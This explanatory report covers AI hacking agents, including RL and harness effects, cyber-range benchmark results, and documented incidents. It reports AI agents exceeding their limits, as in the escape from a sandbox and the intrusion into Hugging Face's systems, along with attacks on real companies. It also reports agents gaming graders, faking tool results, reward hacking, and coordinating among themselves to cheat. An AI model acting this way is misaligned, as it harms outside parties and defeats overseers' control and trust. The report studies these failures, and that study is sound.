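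The planner trained only with GPT-5.4 mini, but it also improved GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Someone who cannot retrain a commercial model could, in principle, train a small planner to direct it. However, the agent was given a description of a known flaw in each task and could read the source code, which made the tasks much easier than finding a way through an unfamiliar network.

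Longer reasoning before each action also takes more computation, and it doesn't always help. In the *Pentest-R1* tests, longer reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on AutoPenBench from 18.2% to 27.3% but lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 15.2% to 9.1%.

### The case for a better harness or a planner

Some researchers think the main weakness of these agents is in the software around the model, which would make further RL less important. *APT-Agent* tested this by removing two parts of its own version of that software, one that corrects faulty commands and one that prevents redundant actions. The success rate fell from 84.3% to 54.3% with the same language model.

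*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 failed attempts by five older systems. In 42% of them, the agent lacked a tool or some knowledge, or used a tool incorrectly. In the other 58%, it had what it needed but planned badly. It forgot a password it had found, pursued a hopeless route for too long, or kept scanning without ever attacking. Deng and colleagues argue that the agent planned badly because it couldn't judge how difficult a route was.

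Their own harness estimates this difficulty from the number of steps remaining, the strength of the evidence, earlier failures and how full the model's working memory is. It uses the estimate to select whether to gather information, attack or give up on a route. On 104 web-security tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 91% with this harness and at most 60% with the older ones. In a practice network of five Windows machines, it gained control of four with this harness and at most two with the older ones. These improvements are larger than the one RL achieved in the experiment by Normann and colleagues, although the tasks are too different to compare directly.

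The most direct challenge to RL comes from CheckMate, in which Wang and colleagues outperformed Claude Code by pairing a classical planner with a language model. The planner retains its findings and doesn't drop a promising route halfway. In one example, CheckMate took over a server in three steps, while Claude Code needed 26 because it kept switching between approaches. When the researchers repeated tasks three times, CheckMate succeeded every time on all of them, while Claude Code succeeded every time on 75% of them.

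CheckMate achieved this without any training of its own, so RL on hacking tasks is not the only way to make a capable model more reliable. But people had to define its actions and the conditions for each one, which is the same upkeep that Schwartz wanted to avoid by using RL. The targets were also single vulnerable applications, so the tests give little evidence about its ability to move through a network.

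A classical planner achieves much less without a capable language model. ChainReactor, an earlier planner for privilege escalation, found a plan for only one of the 12 scenarios when Normann and colleagues tested it. Its formal description of a machine did not cover several of the weaknesses, including passwords left in files. A good harness cannot make up for a weak model either. When Wang and colleagues replaced Sonnet 4.5 with OpenAI's o4-mini in Claude Code, the agent did not confirm an exploitable flaw on any target. It also confirmed none when they kept Sonnet 4.5 and replaced Claude Code with another harness.

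Better models also reduce the value of some harnesses. Deng and colleagues found that the best of the five older systems solved 44% more web tasks than the worst when all used GPT-4o, but only 22.5% more with GPT-5. The gap in percentage points shrank less, from 12 to 9. They argue that many older designs compensated for short memories and poor tool use, which newer models have partly overcome.

None of these experiments can show whether RL or the harness contributes more, because they start from finished commercial models, which Anthropic or OpenAI may already have trained with RL to run commands and correct errors. The experiments do show that performance can improve further without retraining the model, mostly through better decisions about what to try next. Du and colleagues used RL to improve the same decisions, so a planner and RL can partly substitute for each other.

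Training can also make a model less dependent on its harness. In the experiment by Normann and colleagues, the untrained model succeeded 42.1% of the time with detailed instructions and 21.7% with minimal ones. The model trained with both imitation and RL succeeded between 88% and 92% of the time whatever the instructions, although imitation alone had produced most of this robustness. Xiaomi found a similar effect in programming when it varied the harness during RL. Its model's average success rate in three harnesses it had not trained with rose from about 50% to 66%.

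## How far do today's agents get in controlled tests?

Most tests of language-model agents measure the combination of pretraining, RL and harness that a defender would face. The results go out of date within months. In April 2026, one model had just become the first to break through a weakly defended practice network built by the UK's AISI. By the end of November, two newer models had broken through a much better defended one on every completed attempt.

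### Three kinds of test

In a *single-flaw task*, the agent must trigger or exploit a known weakness in a program it is given. Success shows technical skill, but the agent doesn't have to find the program or work out which flaw matters. One example is CVE-Bench, which *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) describes as a set of tasks built from critical flaws in real web applications.

In a *capture-the-flag* puzzle, the agent has to find the weakness itself. These puzzles need few resources to run and are easy to check, but each one typically tests a few skills on a small system designed to have a solution. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) argues that they lack realism and complexity and poorly represent defenders' monitoring.

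Controlled tests are also becoming too easy. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete its expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of them on average and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview passed 68.6%. Scores close to the maximum can hide real differences between models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* found that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, although older benchmarks barely distinguished the two.

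A *cyber range* is a network of many machines built for testing. The agent has to explore it, keep track of passwords and combine weaknesses on different machines, so a range tests whether the agent can sustain a long attack. But ranges take a lot of work to build and a long time to run, so evaluators usually have only a few networks and about ten attempts per model.

### From a known flaw to a working attack

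*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public test of exploitation. Its 898 tasks use real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and 193 in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It must use these to write an exploit that runs code with unauthorized permissions.

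To check for success, the researchers give each target a newly generated secret that the agent can obtain only by running such code. A second AI agent then reads the record of the attempt and judges whether the exploit used the intended flaw. The May 2026 results below are for one attempt per task, with a two-hour limit and the models' safety filters switched off. The researchers first ran the tasks with the targets' standard defences off as well, then repeated the solved tasks with the defences on.

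| Model | Secrets obtained | Tasks solved through the intended flaw | Still solved with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 (17.5%) | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 (13.4%) | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 (6.0%) | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 (1.7%) | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 (1.3%) | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 (0.8%) | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 (0.4%) | 0 |

Defences stopped most of the exploits, including 71% of Mythos Preview's. However, the official score counts as failures 90 cases in which GPT-5.5 obtained the secret through a different flaw, usually one it came across while studying the intended one, even though an attacker would still have succeeded.

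The kernel results matter most for clouds because containers on the same machine share a kernel. GPT-5.5 solved 22 kernel tasks and Mythos Preview solved 12, while no other model solved more than one. With defences on, GPT-5.5 still solved eight and Mythos Preview three.

GPT-5.5 cost $34.55 per task on average, or about $31,000 for the whole benchmark. Each solved task cost about $260 when failures are included. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 were checked slightly more leniently, because only a Claude judge assessed their attempts. In a comparison with human experts on 58 attempts, that judge wrongly accepted two of the 28 exploits that used an unrelated flaw. At the same rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be wrong, too few to change the ranking.

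Nobody knows how many of the tasks can be solved, because the benchmark does not include a reference exploit for every flaw. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any model in its many internal attempts, some of which led to the intrusion at Hugging Face. If all 198 are impossible, a perfect agent would score 78%. The finding also implies that at least one model had solved each of the other 700, although solving a task once in many attempts is much easier than solving it on the first.

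Scores have risen since May. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI reported a score of 33.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, nearly twice Mythos Preview's score. OpenAI allowed longer runs, which may explain part of the increase.

Irregular, an outside evaluator, gave GPT-6 Astra a harder test in September 2026, described in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The targets were current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws or prepared attack routes. GPT-6 Astra did substantially better than the comparison model on easy, medium and hard challenges, but neither model solved any at the highest level, "elite".

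### Attacks on whole networks

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) tested a language-model attacker from Carnegie Mellon University on MHBench, a set of 40 emulated networks. AISI's ranges include The Last Ones, an attack on a simulated company, and Zero Energy, a harder range described in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026).

| | MHBench | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
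|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 22 to 50 machines in each of 40 networks | about 20 machines in four subnetworks | small company network in three separately managed parts |
| Help given | specialised agents that carry out each step | access to the network and standard attack tools | access to the network and standard attack tools, but no passwords |
| Defenders | none | none | automatic protection software, no security team |
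| Model and date | Claude Sonnet 4, 2025 | newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |
| Success | 37 of 40 networks | 6 of 10 attempts | 12 of 12 attempts |
| Time and cost | 12 to 54 minutes and at most $15 per success | see below | median of 15.4 hours and $168 |

In the Carnegie Mellon system, a language model plans the attack but doesn't write the commands itself. It chooses a task, such as scanning part of the network, infecting a machine or copying data, and a specialised agent carries it out using established methods. Other software records the machines, passwords and possible attack paths found so far.

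When the same model wrote its own commands, guided by instructions written with an expert, it succeeded on only three of the 40 networks. It pursued irrelevant tasks, wrote incorrect commands and lost track of its work as the record grew. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 3.5, succeeded on most of the networks with the full system. The harness therefore made a larger difference than the choice of model, although the harness's builders had supplied much of the expertise. The attacks used only publicly known flaws. Success meant obtaining at least one important machine or set of data, which is easier than taking over the whole network.

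Singer and colleagues also tried Caldera, an older tool without a language model. It has more than 1,000 prepared actions and a choice of strategies, including one based on RL, but it made little progress on the ten networks they used for this comparison.

The Last Ones requires a more varied attack. Its 32 steps include scouting, stealing passwords, moving between machines and working out how unfamiliar software functions, and they end with stealing data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, doing so in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

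In May, AISI tested the newer version of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 again. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), GPT-5.5 finished in three of ten attempts, up from two in April. Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system that no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to rank models that score close together, because three successes are compatible with a true success rate from 7% to 65%, and six with a rate from 26% to 88%.

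GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first on The Last Ones in AISI's July results, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The best open-weight model in that comparison, the Chinese GLM-5.2, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's safety filters, so its score is a better guide to what an attacker can use freely. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test from the same month, found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, was significantly behind the newest leading models both on The Last Ones and at writing exploits.

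The cost of an attack on The Last Ones is uncertain. Bowley's *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?* gives a cost of about $80 and a time of around 10 hours for the best run by Opus 4.6, which stopped after 22 steps. Bowley extrapolates from this to roughly $880 for a complete run by Mythos Preview. If failed runs cost as much as complete ones, three successes in ten attempts would cost about $2,900 each, compared with $168 on a better defended network seven months later. The $2,900 figure rests on a rough guess about prices and usage, but the difference is large enough to suggest that costs fell sharply.

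### Zero Energy

The Zero Energy range represents a company with valuable research. Staff sign in through a central system, administrators use a dedicated workstation, and internal traffic is signed or encrypted. AISI spent five months building the range with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. Unlike earlier ranges, which contained a planned chain of weaknesses, it had no deliberately planted attack route.

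AISI told the agent only to obtain the stored, scrambled form of the password for the research department's main administrator account. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, with a median cost of $429 and a median time of 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). An unrelated fault cut GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run short. GPT-5.6 Sol, the July leader on The Last Ones, failed every time.

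Twelve successes in 12 attempts put the true success rate at 74% or more with 95% confidence. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve the range. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Unlike the models in AISI's earlier tests, these models also formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools. An attack policy with a fixed list of actions could not have done this.

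However, a mistake in the range made the task easier than AISI intended. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services from their starting machine without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI described this as a position of "assumed compromise", in which an intruder already has a foothold (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The result is therefore much better evidence of what the models can do inside a network than of whether they can get in. AISI plans to fix the fault and test both starting positions separately.

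Two other conditions helped the models. AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because it worked poorly on the range's virtual machines. The software also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, and a company that installs updates promptly might have closed some of the attack routes.

### What the tests leave out

The most important thing missing from these tests is active defenders. Automatic protection software ran on Zero Energy, but nobody investigated alerts, blocked accounts or disconnected machines. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, cautions that the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Such a team would have time to react during a median run of 15 hours, but the Carnegie Mellon attacks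 finished in under an hour.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested the effect of adding a defender. Without one, language-model attackers had success rates of 41% to 100% on several sets of networks. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.6 defend two of the networks. On one, a simulated military intelligence system, the attacker compromised none of the 15 machines in 48 minutes. On the other, a company network, the defender reduced the number of compromised machines by 45% and tripled the time the attacker needed. Two networks are too few to estimate how much defenders help in general, but these results show that success rates on undefended networks can be much higher than on defended ones.

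Agents in these tests also have little reason to be stealthy. The Last Ones doesn't penalise them for setting off alerts, so an agent can scan everything and keep retrying failed logins. On a monitored network, defenders might notice this behaviour and stop the attack within minutes. An agent might learn to be more careful if alerts lowered its score, but its current score doesn't show whether it would still succeed.

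The tests also have unusually clear goals. On Zero Energy, the agent looked for one specific password record and could recognise it when it found it. A real thief may have to decide which of a company's thousands of files are valuable and when to stop looking. Evaluators prefer goals that a program can check, as do developers who train models with verifiable rewards. The tests therefore resemble the tasks on which RL works best.

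Cheating can inflate scores as well. In AISI's July 2026 tests, all five models sometimes used shortcuts or forbidden actions instead of solving the task as intended. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. ExploitGym's second check is designed to exclude such cases, but a test that requires only the secret would count them as successes.

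Evaluators usually switch off the safety filters that customers face. When ExploitGym turned OpenAI's filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task. The published scores therefore overstate what an ordinary user could do with that model without bypassing the filters.

### Why a score can be too low

An evaluator who stops an agent early can mistake a lack of time for a lack of ability. When ExploitGym raised the time limit from two hours to six, Mythos Preview kept solving new tasks, while Opus 4.6 had made almost all its progress in the first 30 minutes. A short limit therefore understates a capable model's ability more than a weak one's.

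Limits on *tokens*, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, have the same effect. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes runs of The Last Ones with up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that limit. AISI had often limited its smaller tasks to 2.5 million tokens. With that limit, it estimated in February 2026 that the length of tasks models could complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend and solved nearly all of the longest tasks in that set, so AISI could no longer measure how far their ability extended.

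The number of attempts also matters, because an attacker who needs only one success can try several times with several models. ExploitGym counts one attempt per task, while *ExploitBench* (2026) reports both the average and the combined result of three attempts. On ExploitGym, all the models together solved 239 tasks with six-hour runs included, compared with 157 for the best model in two hours.

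Models also fail some tasks because they refuse or give up. GPT-5.4 refused 36 ExploitGym tasks for safety reasons and GLM-5.1 refused 23. Opus 4.7 scored lower than the older Opus 4.6 partly because it often decided early that a flaw was unusable and gave up. Better instructions, or training that discouraged giving up, could raise such scores without adding any technical knowledge.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI calls its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for this range, since a better harness, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results. But the models might do worse on a real network, where defenders could stop them.

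### The missing cloud test

No public test has measured how often an agent can break into a realistic multi-account cloud. Large companies commonly split their cloud systems into many accounts, such as one per product or department, and let identities in one account act in another. An attacker has to work out these permissions as well as move between machines. Zero Energy has no cloud services, although AISI acknowledges that most organisations now depend on them.

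The closest public exercise is still AISI's search on a copy of its own research platform, but AISI did not run repeated attacks to measure a success rate. The cloud tests by Unit 42 and Wiz used purpose-built targets, and outsiders can't repeat Skyhawk's reported takeover.

An agent's success or failure on office networks may not predict how it would do in a cloud. The Astra models showed on Zero Energy that they could investigate unfamiliar systems, an ability that should also help an attacker in a cloud. But Claude Opus 4.8 did far worse on Wiz's cloud challenges than on Wiz's API challenges, so skill in one area can be a poor guide to skill in another. A convincing test of cloud attacks would need several linked accounts, realistic permissions, active monitoring and enough repeated attempts to estimate a success rate.

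## Can reinforcement learning lead a model to attack systems no one told it to attack?

The agents in these tests had permission to attack their targets. In July 2026, however, agents working on ExploitGym also broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. Nobody had told them to do this. A test score doesn't change a model, so if RL was a cause, it must have rewarded similar behaviour earlier, in training.

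### How training reinforces a forbidden shortcut

Automatic grading usually checks only the result of an attempt. A model that copies the answer from a server it was not supposed to access therefore gets the same reward as one that solves the task, and RL makes both behaviors more likely.

Tasks that nobody can solve as intended are particularly risky. Suppose a model attempts such a task eight times under GRPO, which compares each attempt with the average of its group. If one attempt succeeds by using a forbidden shortcut, its advantage is +2.65, while each legitimate failure gets −0.38. If the task were solvable and four legitimate attempts also succeeded, the shortcut and each legitimate success would get only +0.77. The unsolvable task therefore reinforces the shortcut more than three times as strongly.

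Developers can look for shortcuts and penalise them, but broken tasks make this harder too. Suppose a shortcut always works, and the model gets a reward of 1 if developers miss it and −1 if they catch it. If they catch it with probability d, its expected reward is (1 − d) − d = 1 − 2d. On a task that the model solves legitimately half the time, legitimate work has an expected reward of 0.5, so developers have to catch the shortcut more than 25% of the time to make it the worse option. On an impossible task, legitimate work has an expected reward of 0, so they have to catch it more than 50% of the time.

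A penalty can also teach the model to hide what it does. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company adapted a monitor for risky training environments to avoid rewarding evasion. Flawed environments are common. When Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month in spring 2026, it flagged over 10% of those in use for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

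Even rare successful shortcuts can affect training. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. It used the access to download data that shortened its task. At those rates, 100,000 episodes would include about 50 attempts and 10 successes. Each success could receive a large advantage if the other episodes in its group failed.

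Whether this amounts to an attack depends on what the model reached. A participant in *Is Mythos good at cyber*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, notes that Mythos Preview gained extra permissions inside its isolated environment, or *sandbox*, but is not known to have run code on Anthropic's systems outside it. The worry is that training may teach a model to try whatever it can reach when a task gets hard, rather than only that a particular server holds the answers. Unlike knowledge of one server, that habit would carry over to a company the model had never encountered in training.

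### The ROME case

*Let It Flow* (2025), by a team with links to the Chinese company Alibaba, includes an early report of such behaviour. The team used RL to train ROME, a language model for programming and other work with tools, on a system that can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once. Each sandbox has its own limits on network access, so that a misbehaving agent should not affect anything else.

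During training, a firewall raised alerts about traffic from the training servers. Some of the traffic probed internal networks, and some came from cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn digital coins. The team traced the traffic to the model's own tool use, though none of its tasks included instructions to do either.

*Let It Flow* treats the behaviour as a side effect of tool use under RL, but the fact that it happened during RL training does not show that RL caused it. Stronger evidence would be that the activity earned reward or became more frequent as training went on. Rewarded shortcuts explain the mining poorly, because mining coins does not help complete a programming task, whereas probing a network might help a model find an answer. Press accounts of a model that broke free to make money add a motive that the paper does not document.

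The case does show that a model in training can misuse the cloud it runs on without anyone intending an attack, and that the model's developers may at first see only the signs of an ordinary intrusion.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The Hugging Face case is much better documented because both companies and an outside team investigated it. In early July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure the hacking skills of two models with some safeguards switched off. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. The other was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and it carried out most of the intrusion.

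From 8 July, agents got out of their isolated environment and onto the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to their test. They gained access to its production infrastructure between 11 and 13 July by exploiting flaws in its systems and using login credentials that other people had accidentally exposed online.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets at Hugging Face and gained administrator-equivalent access to one Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run containers. They also downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on a single worker to high-level access in several clusters in less than 13 hours. For part of the route, they used credentials found in one place to reach the next.

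Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, when it knew that an autonomous agent was responsible but not which model was involved. The company had found that internal datasets and service credentials had been accessed, but it had found no tampering with the public models or datasets on its site. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own models on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face's investigators recovered roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

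### What OpenAI found in the training records

OpenAI's August 2026 report contains the most direct evidence about RL. After the intrusion, the company searched records of earlier training for similar behaviour. These records included the models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning they write down before they act.

In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, only by sending it inputs and comparing the outputs. The agent found a way to access the original, copied it and earned a positive reward. In another task, an agent had to make a post on a practice website show a particular time, but the website had no function to set one. The agent gained administrator rights on its machine and changed the time from there. OpenAI reports that such behaviour also earned a positive reward.

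The records also describe a similar incident before the July events. In May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent a training task that required files on the internet, which the agent could not reach. After a long search for another solution, the agent tried to break through one of OpenAI's internal services to get the files. It failed, but other agents later got onto the internet without permission. The research model trained during this period.

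OpenAI then measured the rate of out-of-bounds probing, where an agent explores or exploits infrastructure that isn't part of its task, in one of the research model's training runs. The rate rose over the part of the run that OpenAI shows. Cheating in general also increased in the training runs that contributed to the incident, although most of it involved finding answers on public websites or in a program's code history. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but more serious forms, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply.

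This is stronger evidence than the ROME case because OpenAI documents both the reward and the increase. However, the increase can have other causes. A model that gets better at using computers will succeed at more kinds of probing, and harder tasks later in a run could lead to more attempts. OpenAI did not train a second model on the same tasks without rewards for probing, so its records cannot show how much of the increase those rewards caused.

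OpenAI also points out that cheating is hard to distinguish from skill in training, since people often want an agent to find an efficient shortcut. For example, a programmer might be pleased if an agent found an existing solution in a project's history instead of writing a new one. A training environment that punished every unexpected method would also discourage useful behaviour.

### Impossible tasks, long runs and missing safeguards

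The test gave the agents strong reasons to look for other routes. No model had ever solved 198 of the ExploitGym tasks. These tasks were only 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. If OpenAI counted each task once, agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one.

An unsolved task is not necessarily impossible. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw, which is more than OpenAI's 22%. The difference may come from tasks that models solved through another flaw.

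Run time also mattered. OpenAI gave some agents far more computation than its customers can buy, and an agent could become more likely to join the discussion or the attack as its task got harder and as it reasoned more. These two causes are hard to separate, because an agent with an impossible task keeps searching until its budget runs out. OpenAI had also trained the research model to be persistent, so RL may have contributed by making the model less likely to give up, even where it had never rewarded cheating.

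The third difference from normal use was that the agents ran without the filters that block dangerous requests and without the instructions about staying within bounds that OpenAI's commercial products give a model. In preliminary tests after the incident, adding the instructions and harness of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, reduced the tendency to compromise outside infrastructure to less than 1% of its previous level in some cases. This change involved no retraining, which suggests that the tendency depends heavily on context, but the result doesn't explain where the tendency came from.

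The agents also influenced one another. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them. About 1,200 exchanged messages, which is no more than 6% even if there were only 20,000 in total, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Of the 533 agents already in contact with others when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined it.

OpenAI attributes the intrusion to a rare combination of impossible tasks, long runs and messages between agents. RL may also have contributed. An impossible task gives an agent a reason to look for a workaround, and a long run gives it time to find one, but neither determines whether it will attack someone else's systems or report that it is stuck. Training can affect that choice. To measure its effect, researchers would have to compare models with different training in the same situation.

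### The outside assessment

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 records of agent runs and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a somewhat different motive from the one OpenAI and Hugging Face give.

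According to OpenAI, the agents were looking for solutions to steal. Hugging Face, in a later account quoted in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, similarly believed that they were trying to cheat on the benchmark. METR agrees that they were cheating, but found that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of making contact, agents had worked out how to produce the secret string for any task without solving it. They held back because ExploitGym's published description led them to expect a second check on how they had obtained the string.

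OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have received full marks by submitting the strings, so they did not need to attack Hugging Face even to cheat. Many of them instead worked on ways to get past the nonexistent check, and some searched Hugging Face for clues about it.

METR's account fits what OpenAI calls *reward-seeking*, in which a model forms an idea of what its grader rewards and adapts its behaviour to match. Ordinary reward hacking can be a fixed habit that happened to earn points, but a reward-seeking model can also respond to a grader it has never encountered or has wrongly imagined, which makes its behaviour harder to predict from the training tasks alone.

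Reward-seeking does not explain everything. Some agents risked their own task by running experiments to collect information for the others. In several cases, they had already seen an answer they weren't supposed to have and reasoned that their own score was lost anyway. OpenAI also points to training, in which it had rewarded models for working together through an official collaboration tool. It believes this habit carried over to situations where collaboration was not allowed.

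METR found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined it because they expected the results to be useful and were generally inclined to help other agents. About 7% of the records contained tool results that the agents had faked while testing ways to deceive the scorer. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, and the agents were rarely trying to deceive people.

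METR's conclusions about motive draw on more material than its three investigators could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. This is an important weakness, because agents based on the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators found that Sol's summaries were often written from the perspective of the agents it was reviewing. They also had no access to the research model, which OpenAI had shut down, so they could not test how it would behave under other conditions.

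METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how training had produced the behaviour. METR could confirm that impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat, but it did not check OpenAI's training records. The evidence that rewarded probing increased during training therefore comes only from OpenAI.

### A model trained to cheat

An experiment at Anthropic comes closest to testing whether RL can cause such attacks. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model with RL on 80 environments from Anthropic's real training that they knew were open to cheating. They then placed the model in simulated situations based on recent incidents, with another language model generating the results of its actions.

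In a simulation of the Hugging Face case, the trained model stole credentials, moved through the cluster it was running on, used Hugging Face to look for the answers and tried to take control of the grader. In another simulation, the model was told that it had real internet access and that outside systems were off limits, but it attacked them even after describing them as real. In a third, it found notes from an earlier agent that had considered attacking Hugging Face but stopped for ethical reasons. The model checked that the target seemed real, then attacked it.

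Before this training, the same model never made an unauthorised attack. This is the best available evidence that RL can produce the behaviour, because the researchers chose the training and compared the model before and after it. OpenAI's records, by contrast, come from training that the company analysed only after something had gone wrong.

The experiment is limited evidence about ordinary training. The researchers deliberately chose flawed environments, whereas a normal training run mixes flawed and sound ones. The model may therefore have practiced cheating far more than a commercial model would. The model's targets were also simulated.

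Comparing the model before and after training also cannot separate the effect of rewarded cheating from the effect of additional RL. Giving a second copy of the model the same amount of RL on tasks that don't reward cheating would separate the two. Anthropic's public models, which have also gone through RL, provide a partial check. None of those that Anthropic tested in the cybersecurity simulations misbehaved to the same degree.

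The trained model appeared well behaved outside tasks that had a clear grader or a chance to cheat for a high score. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or sabotage research. The result suggests a fairly narrow danger, that a model may do serious harm to finish a task without having a hostile goal of its own. A developer who tested such a model only on ordinary conversations could easily miss the problem.

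The experiment suggests that removing flaws from training environments should help, and Anthropic reports that training on good behaviour can also substantially reduce reward hacking. But Anthropic does not consider cheating in training the only cause of such incidents, and Qi and colleagues call it a plausible risk factor. That description is also reasonable for the Hugging Face case. The experiment shows that rewarded cheating can lead to attacks, and OpenAI had rewarded cheating, according to its records, but neither source shows how much this contributed in July.

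### When the route was already open

A model can attack outside systems without breaking out of a sandbox. A September 2026 assessment by Anthropic covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during capture-the-flag tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but an outside company had set up the tests incorrectly and left the connection open.

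In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public collection that programmers use. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped after identifying the accounts as real.

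Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models wrote that they were in a simulation. It later revised this view because Mythos 5 had ignored considerable evidence that the internet was real. The researchers reran the model from various points in the record and made it clearer that its surroundings were real. The model was then more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

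Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead with the attack much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. Clearly stating which systems are in scope might therefore prevent some incidents, but it cannot be relied on for every model.

Anthropic's search for a cause in training was less conclusive than OpenAI's. In some of its RL records, Anthropic found *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. But the company could not identify a single root cause, and the rate did not rise during training, which counts against the idea that its training environments directly rewarded biased reasoning. This finding is less informative about the second problem Anthropic identified, recklessness in pursuit of a task, which is closer to what Qi and colleagues produced with RL.

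Incidents this severe appear to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million records from tests, training and other internal work and found no other case as serious as these four. This is limited evidence, however, because only a fraction of the agents in those records had internet access. An agent without access may behave safely only because it cannot reach any outside system to attack.

Models also took advantage of smaller openings. In recent internal tests of unreleased models, Anthropic found that models had exploited various misconfigured sandboxes, though none of these cases compromised systems outside the sandbox. In August, AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during an AISI cybersecurity test. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so the problem isn't limited to misconfigured tests.

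Hugging Face reported the July intrusion to law enforcement. Anthropic briefly paused its internal cybersecurity tests while it added safeguards. It also argued that the world would benefit from a lawful, verifiable way to coordinate the pace of AI development across the industry.

### Are newer models better behaved?

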